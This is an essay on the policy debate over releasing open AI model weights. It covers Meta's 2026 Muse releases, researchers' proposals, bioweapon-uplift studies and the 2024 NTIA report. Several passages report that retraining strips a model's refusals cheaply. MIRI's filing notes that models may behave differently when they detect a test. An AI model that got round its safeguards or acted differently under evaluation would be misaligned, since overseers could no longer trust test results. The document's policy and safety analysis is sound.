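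Whether Meta can release a model's weights openly depends largely on which mitigations count. Several of the cybersecurity measures Meta lists, such as identity checks, rate limits and monitoring for abuse, work only when Meta or a partner runs the model. In one illustration for biological risks, a model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical attempts to get around its refusals. A person with the weights could train those refusals away. But Meta says it will test planned open releases against people able to retrain the model, and will itself train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable it could become. If Meta applies these tests strictly, a model rated high will rarely qualify for open release until someone finds safeguards that survive retraining.

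Between the two frameworks, Zuckerberg's public tone changed. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as broadly as possible. But he also said it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, pointed out that keeping models closed would also give Meta more control over how it made money from them. On an earnings call that day, Zuckerberg himself told investors that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether publishing them would mainly help competitors.

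### Which Muse models are open

Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed many developers, and Meta spent heavily on a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Meta released the group's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as closed, a break with the company's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

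The first one appeared four months later, on 10 August, a few weeks after Meta signed an open letter in support of open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported the release of the model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from the larger, closed Muse Spark, and it can run on a laptop. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, called the company's most advanced model on the market. Meta had launched 1.2 as a closed model five days earlier, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

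Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. By then, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model, because it had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company had not decided whether to publish the newer model's weights.

| Model | Date (2026) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
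| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed at launch; Meta published an open version in October |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Closed at launch; Meta undecided about publishing |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers working together. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) said the company published the model to bring the benefits of advanced AI to everyone and to help safety research across the field. Zuckerberg had given a third reason in August, that America should lead in open models, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) emphasised it. The licence again includes commercial limits, though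 many developers can use the model for free.

Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later. By then, Meta could no longer withdraw the model if outsiders found a serious mistake. Meta did not explain in the announcement whether the extra training would survive an attempt to remove it.

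### Principle, safety or commercial interest

Meta closed Muse Spark in April, but six months later it published a version of the model's more capable successor, 1.2. If safety had driven the April decision, Meta should have been at least as reluctant to publish 1.2. Safety may still have been the reason if Meta had since improved its safeguards, or if strong Chinese releases had reduced the marginal risk, although Meta's new framework was supposed to discount other companies' AI. But Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason for the pause. He wrote in August that Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", and did not say that any model had crossed a risk threshold.

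Commercial interest fits the timing better. Meta's 2024 argument depended on the company not selling access to models. By 2026, it had begun to favour proprietary models that it could charge for, as Jewish World Review noted, and Zuckerberg was planning to auction extra computing power to paying users. *Life After Llama* likewise linked the move to closed models with competition for business customers. Meta can still afford to give models away because most of its money comes from advertising, which PPC Land put at $59.36 billion in a single quarter. But each model it gives away now competes with something it wants to sell.

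The return to openness also made business sense. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, set itself apart from them and gain an argument for government support. Futurum Group saw it as a way to get Meta's technology onto other companies' hardware. Publishing 1.2 once 1.3 was available let Meta gain these advantages while keeping its best model back. Zuckerberg had named the commercial considerations in advance, in 2024 and again on the 2025 earnings call. Without those statements, a commercial explanation for both opening and closing would be more suspect, since almost any company decision can look profitable afterwards.

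Principle still seems to influence Meta's decisions about open release. Zuckerberg and LeCun defended open models for years, and Meta could have stayed closed after April 2026, as its largest American rivals mostly did. But the principle has become less specific. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future with AI. In 2026 he promised "some" open models and put more emphasis on giving everyone access, which a free closed service can also provide.

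Zuckerberg's views on regulation make him hard to place in either camp. He warned in August that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, and he rejected "a rigid process and review timeline" for government checks. Most accelerationists would share those positions. But he also proposed giving the government early versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before release. He said that Meta's board would approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them, and he urged other companies to do something similar. The board is a limited check, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace its members. He accepts that some models should stay closed, but he disagrees with most safety advocates about which ones and about whether anyone outside the company should be able to enforce that limit.

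## Safety researchers who supported releasing current models

Many people who feared advanced AI did not object to Meta's releases in 2023 and 2024. Sam Marks, a safety researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023) that Llama 2 probably made no significant new harm possible. He thought publishing it had been good for the world, partly because it helped research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He also thought safety advocates generally worried too much about open models, but he wanted a rule that could stop a company from publishing a later, more dangerous model.

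Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, took a similar position in July 2024. He argued that people should start with a presumption in favour of open source because it had driven technical progress for decades, and that open weights had been key to interpretability. He thought it was easy to be too frightened of terrorists using open models to make bioweapons, and worried more that a government such as North Korea's could become capable of killing billions. He did expect attackers to outpace defenders in the long run, because AI would speed up the invention of weapons while human bodies stayed as vulnerable as ever. OpenAI sold access to closed models, so he was not arguing for its apparent commercial interest.

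Others wanted developers to commit in advance to limits on open releases. In a 2024 debate about Llama and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, one participant saw no particular harm in either release but wanted every developer of such models to say publicly that it would stop releasing weights at some point, and to give clear criteria for when. The participant argued that without such criteria, general enthusiasm for open source might make it harder to stop when necessary.

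### A delay before release

Marks modelled his rule on how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the people who can fix it, gives them a reasonable time to do so, and then publishes the details. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that data is genuine, it announced that the attack worked but waited 90 days before releasing the code. The deadline gives companies a reason to act, and publication helps other researchers find related flaws.

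Under Marks's version for AI, someone would first test which new harms a model could cause if anyone could download it. The testers would need everything that users would have, including the ability to retrain the model and access to the best closed systems. They would disclose the dangers they found to people who could address them, and the developer would help those people prepare. If the model could write convincing, personalized scam emails, for instance, email users would need a reliable detector. If it could guide a layperson in making a pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders. The developer could publish the model once society could cope with everyone having it, but would never publish one that enabled an unstoppable attack. Llama 2 could have been released immediately because nothing needed to be fixed first.

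Unlike a security researcher, the developer could not set a deadline, so if a defence took ten years, the developer would have to withhold the weights for ten years. Marks realised that other parties could then stall, and suggested that governments fine them. Ngo liked the idea but wanted a fixed period, because special interests and bureaucracy could prolong an open-ended one. He would also require the delay only if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. Until then he was content with the existing lag, which he put at a year or two. A fixed period is harder to abuse, but it would end even if nobody had built the defences.

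Marks said he only about half endorsed his own proposal. He admitted that if dangerous models arrived within a few years and defences did not, the proposal would amount to a ban "with extra steps". One commenter expected it to be a ban from the start, because nobody can prove that a model has no new harmful uses and most small developers could not afford the testing. Applying the rule only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, a change suggested later in the discussion, would address the cost to small developers but not the problem of proving that a model has no new harmful uses.

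The proposal also works best when open models are well behind closed ones. Marks imagined a lag of two years, during which defenders could use the stronger closed systems to detect and block attacks. He judged Llama 2 to be slightly worse than a closed model OpenAI had released 20 months earlier. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson (2026) put the lag at only 6 to 12 months, and the British estimate for cyber capabilities that July was even shorter.

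Dickson supports open source and does not want to regulate it today, but he doubts that defenders could use their lead over open models to stop bioterrorism. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had told him that closed systems would soon be powerful enough to find and stop any terrorist group building a bioweapon with an open model about a year behind. Dickson replied that this would require something close to global surveillance, which few AI leaders are willing to advocate and no country could impose on the others. He also thought the biological danger already existed in an early form, while Kokotajlo's "army of superintelligences" did not.

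Supporters of open models object to the delay itself. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warned of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control. Brooks used to run public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open models, but people outside the industry share the concern. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if the weights are open, though it accepts that open weights also benefit criminals. A delay of a few months would leave users with a slightly worse model that they still controlled. Brooks's objection is much stronger against a rule with no deadline, such as Marks's.

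### How open weights help safety research

Marks had used open weights in his own work. In October 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements. They fed simple factual statements to Meta's LLaMA models and recorded the models' internal activity. True and false statements formed separate clusters. When the researchers altered the activity along the line between the clusters, the model treated false statements as true, and vice versa. A reliable way to read these representations might let researchers detect when a model outputs a statement it internally represents as false. Researchers outside the developer could not have run this experiment on a closed model without special access.

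This sort of work explains much of safety researchers' support for open weights, though it also gives them a professional interest. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi acknowledged in July 2026 that academics, himself included, cheer for open models because the models are "a lifeline" for their research. He did not dismiss the security concerns.

EleutherAI, which Stella Biderman directed when she criticised the LLaMA leak, went further and built open models for researchers to study. It later worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on a study that Casper, who took part, described in late 2025. The team removed material about biological hazards from the training data, trained a model, and then tried to teach it the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of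 hundred at best. The filtered model resisted for far longer, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The team had to train its models from scratch, so downloading Llama would not have been enough. The study therefore supports EleutherAI's fuller openness more than it supports Meta's.

It is less clear how much safety research depends on the most capable open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post by a safety advocate, listed help for outside researchers as a major benefit of releasing them. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, a limit on only the largest models would do little harm to their work. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain but noted that researchers also used a 70-billion-parameter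 Llama and would probably move to larger models over time. The author also accepted that the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Outsiders can use the same weights to make AI more capable. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was rarely the best model of its kind, but hobbyists developed many new techniques around it. According to the 2025 post, though, open models might slow progress by taking revenue from the leading companies, which would reduce investment. If that effect is large, accelerationists who support open weights are partly working against their own aim.

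### Calls for stricter limits

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun but disagree with him about open weights. Hinton has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. Publishing the weights removes the cost of training a model, which otherwise keeps most criminals from having one.

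In July 2024, Bengio asked whether someone who had the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus should share it publicly. If the answer was obvious, he wrote, people should think twice about publishing the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A reader pointed out that the US National Institutes of Health has published the smallpox genome. But publishing a genome is safe only while very few people can turn it into a virus, and a capable model might increase their number. Bengio's comparison was about AGI, so it doesn't conflict with having welcomed Llama 2.

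The people who protested outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023 did object to the company's existing policy. Holly Elmore, who advocated pausing AI development, organised the demonstration against what the protesters called "irreversible proliferation". They fit the stereotype more closely than any other safety advocates active in this period. They were right that Meta could not take its models back. Whether this mattered for Llama 2 depends on how much harm the model could do, and Marks thought it could do little new harm.

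In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues took a position between the protesters and Zuckerberg. They accepted that open source had usually done more good than harm, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be so dangerous that developers should not publish them, "at least not initially". They wanted developers to assess the risks rigorously before each release, including what other people could make the model do by retraining it. Where the danger was too great, developers should look for other ways to provide the benefits, such as staged release or supervised access for selected researchers. They also called for detailed standards, drawn up with open-source developers, on which parts of a model to release, and for governments to enforce safety rules when the stakes were high enough. Supervised access would preserve much of the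 research, but the developer would choose the researchers and could exclude its critics.

A spring 2023 survey gives a rough idea of specialists' views. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and 51 experts replied. One statement was that the companies should keep powerful models closed until they could show that open-sourcing them was "sufficiently safe".

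| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 29 | 57% |
| Somewhat agree | 14 | 27% |
| Neither | 1 | 2% |
| Somewhat disagree | 6 | 12% |
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 2% |

The 84 percent agreement does not settle where safety experts stood, because the statement is easy to accept. Few people would say that a company should publish a powerful model without good reason to think it safe enough. Schuett and colleagues first labelled the item "no open-sourcing", then changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misunderstanding. They gave no time frame, so some respondents may have been thinking of existing models and others of AGI. It is more surprising that seven people disagreed with such mild wording. Only two of the 50 statements drew a larger share of disagreement. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, but the seven may have objected to the statement's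 placing the burden of proof on the developer.

Schuett and colleagues chose people with experience in AGI safety and governance, so their sample did not represent AI researchers as a whole. About half of the sample worked at AI companies, many of which profit from closed models, but they agreed with the statement no more than the academics did. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

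### Testing whether models help people make bioweapons

The best-known experiment from this period took place at MIT. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues asked 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The team chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so an attack with it would probably fail.

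The participants had one to three hours to search the web and question two versions of Llama 2. One was Meta's own chat version, which would refuse dangerous requests, and the other had been retrained by an outside developer, for about $200, to answer everything. The team told participants to state their murderous intentions openly so that they would trigger even Meta's imperfect safeguards. This let the chat version stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards.

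Meta's version almost always refused, and the retrained one nearly always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the retrained version much more useful. None of them got a complete plan, though one came very close, and false information from the models wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers themselves could get all the key information from the retrained version in under an hour, but they already knew what to ask for and could recognise its mistakes.

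Gopal and colleagues showed that anyone can remove Llama 2's refusals for very little money. They could not show that the model made people more dangerous than a search engine would have, because their study had no group that used only the web. Marks pointed this out in a footnote. Even someone who worked with several of the researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, complained that the paper's intended message seemed unclear.

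Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a model makes the information much easier to find and understand, even if it is available elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. This is plausible, but measuring how much easier a model makes it requires comparing people who have one with people who do not.

Many of the people most worried about AI were sceptical of this evidence. In November 2023, a critique titled "Propaganda or Science" appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety advocates write. It had 193 points from readers in an undated snapshot of the forum's *Open Source AI* list of posts, while Marks's proposal, posted a day later, had 62.

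The MIT team also agreed with Marks that unrestricted access to existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good. They expected that access to later models would, however good the safeguards. They described themselves as supporters of open technology who "profoundly regret these findings". Critics objected to their funding from Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work. But a funder concerned about AI risk would presumably have preferred a paper that also found existing models dangerous.

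In a study published in January 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams play terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts judged whether the plans would work, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This supported those who had defended the release of Llama 2. However, the study had so few teams that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it tested only models from 2023.

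By 2026, RAND's result was weak evidence about the best models. Dickson cites a virology test on which leading closed models outperformed expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. On another test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent and human experts 60 percent. A January 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with bioweapons. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it could not rule this out for its Claude Opus 4. The size of the risk remains uncertain, because a high test score does not mean that a novice could carry out the laboratory work. But Marks's safety case for Llama 2, that it was too weak to matter, no longer applies to models near the frontier.

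### Who sets the threshold

Supporting the release of current models but not future ones requires someone to decide when releases should stop. Marks did not say who, and his proposal had question marks in place of the name of the body that would certify models. Others who accepted some kind of limit had different ideas about where it should be and who should apply it.

| Proposal | When to withhold the weights | Who decides |
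|---|---|---|
| Marks | Until society can withstand the new harms the model enables | Left open |
| Ngo | For a fixed period, if open models are likely to catch up with closed ones | Whoever makes the delay compulsory |
| Seger and colleagues | When a risk assessment finds that extreme danger outweighs the benefits | Developers, with governments overseeing high-stakes cases |
| Gopal and colleagues | When insurance against a catastrophe costs too much | Insurers, after lawmakers define a catastrophe |
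| *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* | When a model can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy itself on its own | Probably developers and governments, acting in their own interest |

Instead of naming a single regulator, Gopal and colleagues would make developers who release weights liable for any catastrophe the model helped cause, whoever caused it, and require them to buy insurance. Developers would then have a reason to pay for good tests, because convincing results would lower their premiums. A harmless model would cost almost nothing to insure. This solution is elegant if insurers can estimate the risk, but they usually rely on records of past losses, and no AI-enabled pandemic has happened.

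The 2025 post argues that safety advocates should not campaign even against the release of a model able to help amateurs make bioweapons. The author expected such a release to kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a major pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, by the post's count. An extra 0.1 percent chance each year of a pandemic that size would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so the post's figure requires about three times that chance or a deadlier disease. The author put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and argued that open models reduce it by helping safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

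With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of everyone's death by one in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives on average, as many as such releases would kill in a year by the post's estimate. Someone who takes both dangers seriously can therefore accept the release. But nobody can measure an effect that small. If open models increase the chance of a takeover by the same amount, perhaps because more people would run a dangerous model carelessly, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. The author called the release "a large tax in blood" and declined to advocate it.

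All these limits concern mass death or loss of control, so they don't address harm that open models already cause. Casper cites a report from the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, that offenders prefer to generate such images with open models because they can run them privately, without any company seeing what they make. Marks may well be right that Llama 2, a language model, had caused no significant new harm, but the same claim would be wrong about open models in general.

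Some safety advocates wanted to oppose early releases to set a precedent. They feared that each release that passed without disaster would make supporters of open weights more confident and later limits harder to win. The 2025 post rejects this argument because it asks people to pick a damaging fight over a release they do not believe is harmful. Opposing harmless releases also makes later warnings less credible. Marks was already worried in 2023 that weak arguments about open models were creating hostility among programmers and might turn a resolvable disagreement into a lasting conflict.

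A developer's past openness does not seem to commit it strongly to staying open. Meta published Llama models for three years but kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. OpenAI had planned a similar change from the beginning. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI announced its founding, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that as the company came closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He worried that someone unscrupulous could use published work to build unsafe AI, but he also gave recruitment as the reason for sharing everything in the meantime.

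Sutskever's message shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a policy. A company that publishes early models and withholds later ones may be responding to danger, or may be giving away what has little value and keeping what it can sell. Criteria published in advance would help people tell the difference, as the participant in the 2024 debate recognised. But if only careful developers followed them, the criteria would mainly determine who publishes first. Each rival's release lowers the marginal risk of the next one and so makes it easier to defend, even if no company feels bound by its past releases.

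### Whose views have changed

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, has changed his view the most. In 2021 he argued that publishing a large language model would help safety research, but by 2023 he was campaigning for governments to halt the largest training runs. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who led the MIT group, had long argued for more openness in science before he concluded that future models would be too dangerous to publish. Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its work openly, but his 2016 message suggests that he had always expected to stop sharing it.

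Hinton and Bengio stand by their warnings. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, accepts that the benefits of releasing weaker models may outweigh the risks. Marks made a similar argument about Llama 2.

Marks and Ngo attached conditions to their support, and circumstances have since changed. Under Marks's rule, Meta could have published Llama 2 without any preparation, but a developer whose model could help a novice make a pathogen would have to withhold the weights until defences were ready. Ngo wanted a compulsory delay if open models threatened to catch up, and the gap is now well below the year or two he hoped for. Either of them could oppose a release in 2026 without contradicting what he wrote in 2023 or 2024.

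## The 2024 NTIA report on open-weight models

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 began the main official attempt in the United States to settle who should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. In section 4.6, Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models, report to him on their risks and benefits, and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did the work. NTIA could propose rules but had no power to make them.

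NTIA accepted comments from 21 February to 27 March 2024 and received 332. Its questions, published in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), included how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone could regain control of published weights, and whether the computing power used in training would remain useful for identifying risky models. NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to monitor risks and prepare to act.

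Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, but it needed at least tens of billions of parameters, which NTIA took to mean 10 billion or more. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, but only Llama 2 was large enough to qualify. People who generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, use models far below the threshold. The best-documented harm from open models therefore fell outside the report's formal scope, although NTIA discussed it.

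### Three conditions for marginal risk

NTIA built its analysis on marginal risk, and NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when a similar model is closed.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond what already published weights allow.

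A new open model that can write scam emails fails the first condition if closed models write them equally well and their operators rarely notice the misuse. A model fails the second if it only repeats hacking instructions that anyone can find with a web search, and the third if it is no better at hacking than a model people can already download. NTIA added the third condition because a restriction can affect only models that developers have not yet released.

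This approach keeps a government from restricting open models for dangers that other models and technologies also pose. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, so supporters could not credit open weights with advantages that closed models also provide. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not justify publishing an unsafe model.

NTIA said commenters generally agreed with the approach. It cited Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which favoured openness to some degree, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats.

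### The six-step framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of how to measure marginal risk, using a threat-analysis method adapted from computer security. It came out on 27 February 2024, a day after NTIA's questions appeared in the Federal Register. In a later filing from Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), researchers from the same group urged NTIA to adopt marginal risk. Academics led the paper, but its 25 authors also included Joelle Pineau of Meta, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, and employees of GitHub and Hugging Face, all of which had a stake in open models.

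The framework has six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or governments automate the search for flaws they can exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Measure the existing risk | Attackers already have free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
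| 3. List existing defences | Layered security, patches and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | Users can fine-tune open models on a particular person, and real people have suffered harm |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend against it | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Difficult, though platforms can act against specialised models and the images themselves |
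| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools, and better models do not favour attackers | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The finding on sexual images shows that the framework can produce results unfavourable to open models. The finding on software flaws depended on the models of early 2024. They listed their assumptions partly so that others could revise the judgement if models improved faster than defences.

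Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, including the MIT influenza experiment. They wrote that these six studies could not establish an increased risk on their own, though this did not mean the studies were wrong. Participants in the debate often confuse a finding of little added danger, which is evidence of safety, with a lack of good studies, which is not. The paper also found that existing research could not determine the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse.

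They acknowledged other limits. Their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough to determine whether a developer should publish a model. It covers only dangers that someone has already identified. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Many safety advocates worry most about those scenarios, so they could accept every step of the framework and still think it incomplete.

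### How small additions become a large risk

The main objection to judging models by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance each year that people cause a catastrophe with existing tools, and that a regulator blocks any model that would add more than 0.5 percentage points to that risk. If ten developers then publish models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last, every release could stay under the limit while the total risk keeps growing.

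| Stage | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Points added by this release | Points added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 1.0% | – | – |
| After release 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After release 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After release 5 | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| After release 10 | 5.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The regulator compares each model with the ones already public, as in NTIA's third condition, and approves all ten. The yearly chance of a catastrophe has now risen from 1 percent to 5 percent. If it stayed there for a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent at the original level. A regulator who compared each model with the original level of risk would have stopped at the second release.

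A fixed starting point creates a different problem. Suppose a foreign company has published release 5 and an American company wants to publish an equally capable model. Measured from the start, the American model adds two points and fails, but blocking it would prevent almost nothing because anyone can download the foreign one. The moving comparison correctly shows what a single decision will change, while the fixed comparison shows what a rule could prevent if it covered every developer, which would take agreement between countries. Meta used a moving comparison in its 2025 safety framework and a fixed one in its 2026 framework.

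The example also assumes that defences never improve. If better defences removed 0.3 points after each release, the yearly chance would reach only 2 percent after ten releases. This is why Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their framework, though someone still has to fund and implement them.

NTIA partly avoided the objection by asking about a "set" of future models instead of one model at a time. A regulator who considered all ten releases together would see the full four points. But NTIA did not say how large the set should be or how far ahead a regulator should look.

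### What the commenters wanted

The filings help test whether people divide into two camps, because everyone answered the same questions at the same time. The most informative filing is MIRI (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, is among the most pessimistic organisations in AI safety. Yet it told NTIA that current models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that their value to outside researchers was an important reason to make them more open.

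MIRI wanted much stricter treatment of later models. It said that developers should publish weights only if they were confident that this would not cause significant harm, and it doubted that anyone could be confident of that yet. No test can rule out a dangerous ability, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Even a model that lacked a dangerous ability could acquire it when someone fine-tuned the published weights. MIRI therefore asked the government to arrange supervised access for researchers, so that they could study a powerful model's internals without the weights spreading.

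If nobody can rule out hidden abilities, MIRI cannot be sure that current models are safe either, and it said only that they were "likely" safe. It relied on the judgement that a model which performs poorly at most difficult tasks will not suddenly help destroy a city. That judgement was reasonable in 2024, but it gives less reassurance as models improve.

OpenAI (2024) supported both open and closed releases. It had published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 after a gradual release revealed no significant misuse, but kept GPT-3 closed, partly to earn money and partly so that it could respond to abuse. As a recent example of such a response, it cited working with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models.

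OpenAI thought that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It did not think that developers of cheaper models should have to run such tests. For open models, it thought the tests should include versions retrained to cause harm. If a model proved dangerous, its developer could warn the operators of critical infrastructure and limit access while they prepared. OpenAI compared this to security researchers delaying publication of software flaws. Marks had made the same comparison a few months earlier.

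Meta (2024) argued that restricting American open models would hand leadership in AI to other countries. It compared such limits with export controls on encryption, many of which the government later abandoned. It also said that closed models create "an illusion of security", since thieves or careless employees can release their weights. But it wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced", noting that it had limited access to Audiobox, a speech generator that people could use to impersonate someone, and had not published a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta wanted developers to keep making these decisions, using common tests and thresholds that government scientists would develop.

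The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises about thirty other filings. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, and was especially suspicious of AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. OpenAI's filing only partly fits that suspicion, because it wanted open and closed models to face the same testing and would have exempted most small developers. But this rule would still burden open models more because, as OpenAI acknowledged, users can often remove their safeguards.

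EleutherAI said restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, drafted a joint letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology on the value of openness. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted official risk categories and thresholds but feared that excessive restrictions would concentrate the market in a few companies. Databricks, which released an open model on the day comments were due, wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level".

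| Organisation | Restrict weights now? | Restrict weights later? | Monitoring and other government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Developers should decide case by case | Develop common tests and thresholds |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Wary of rules for open models alone | Wary of rules for open models alone | Treat open and closed models alike |
| OpenAI | No | Developers of the costliest models should reduce severe risks before release | Help develop tests, with voluntary cooperation from companies |
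| Databricks | No | Regulate risky uses instead | Place duties on companies that deploy models |
| GitHub | No, the evidence does not support it | Weigh evidence of harm against benefits | Monitor the ecosystem to guide responses |
| The Future Society | Avoid overly restrictive policies | Tie limits to test results, with an "unacceptable-risk" category | Set risk categories and thresholds |
| MIRI | No, current models should be more open | Yes, unless developers can be confident of safety | Audit developers and update thresholds quickly |

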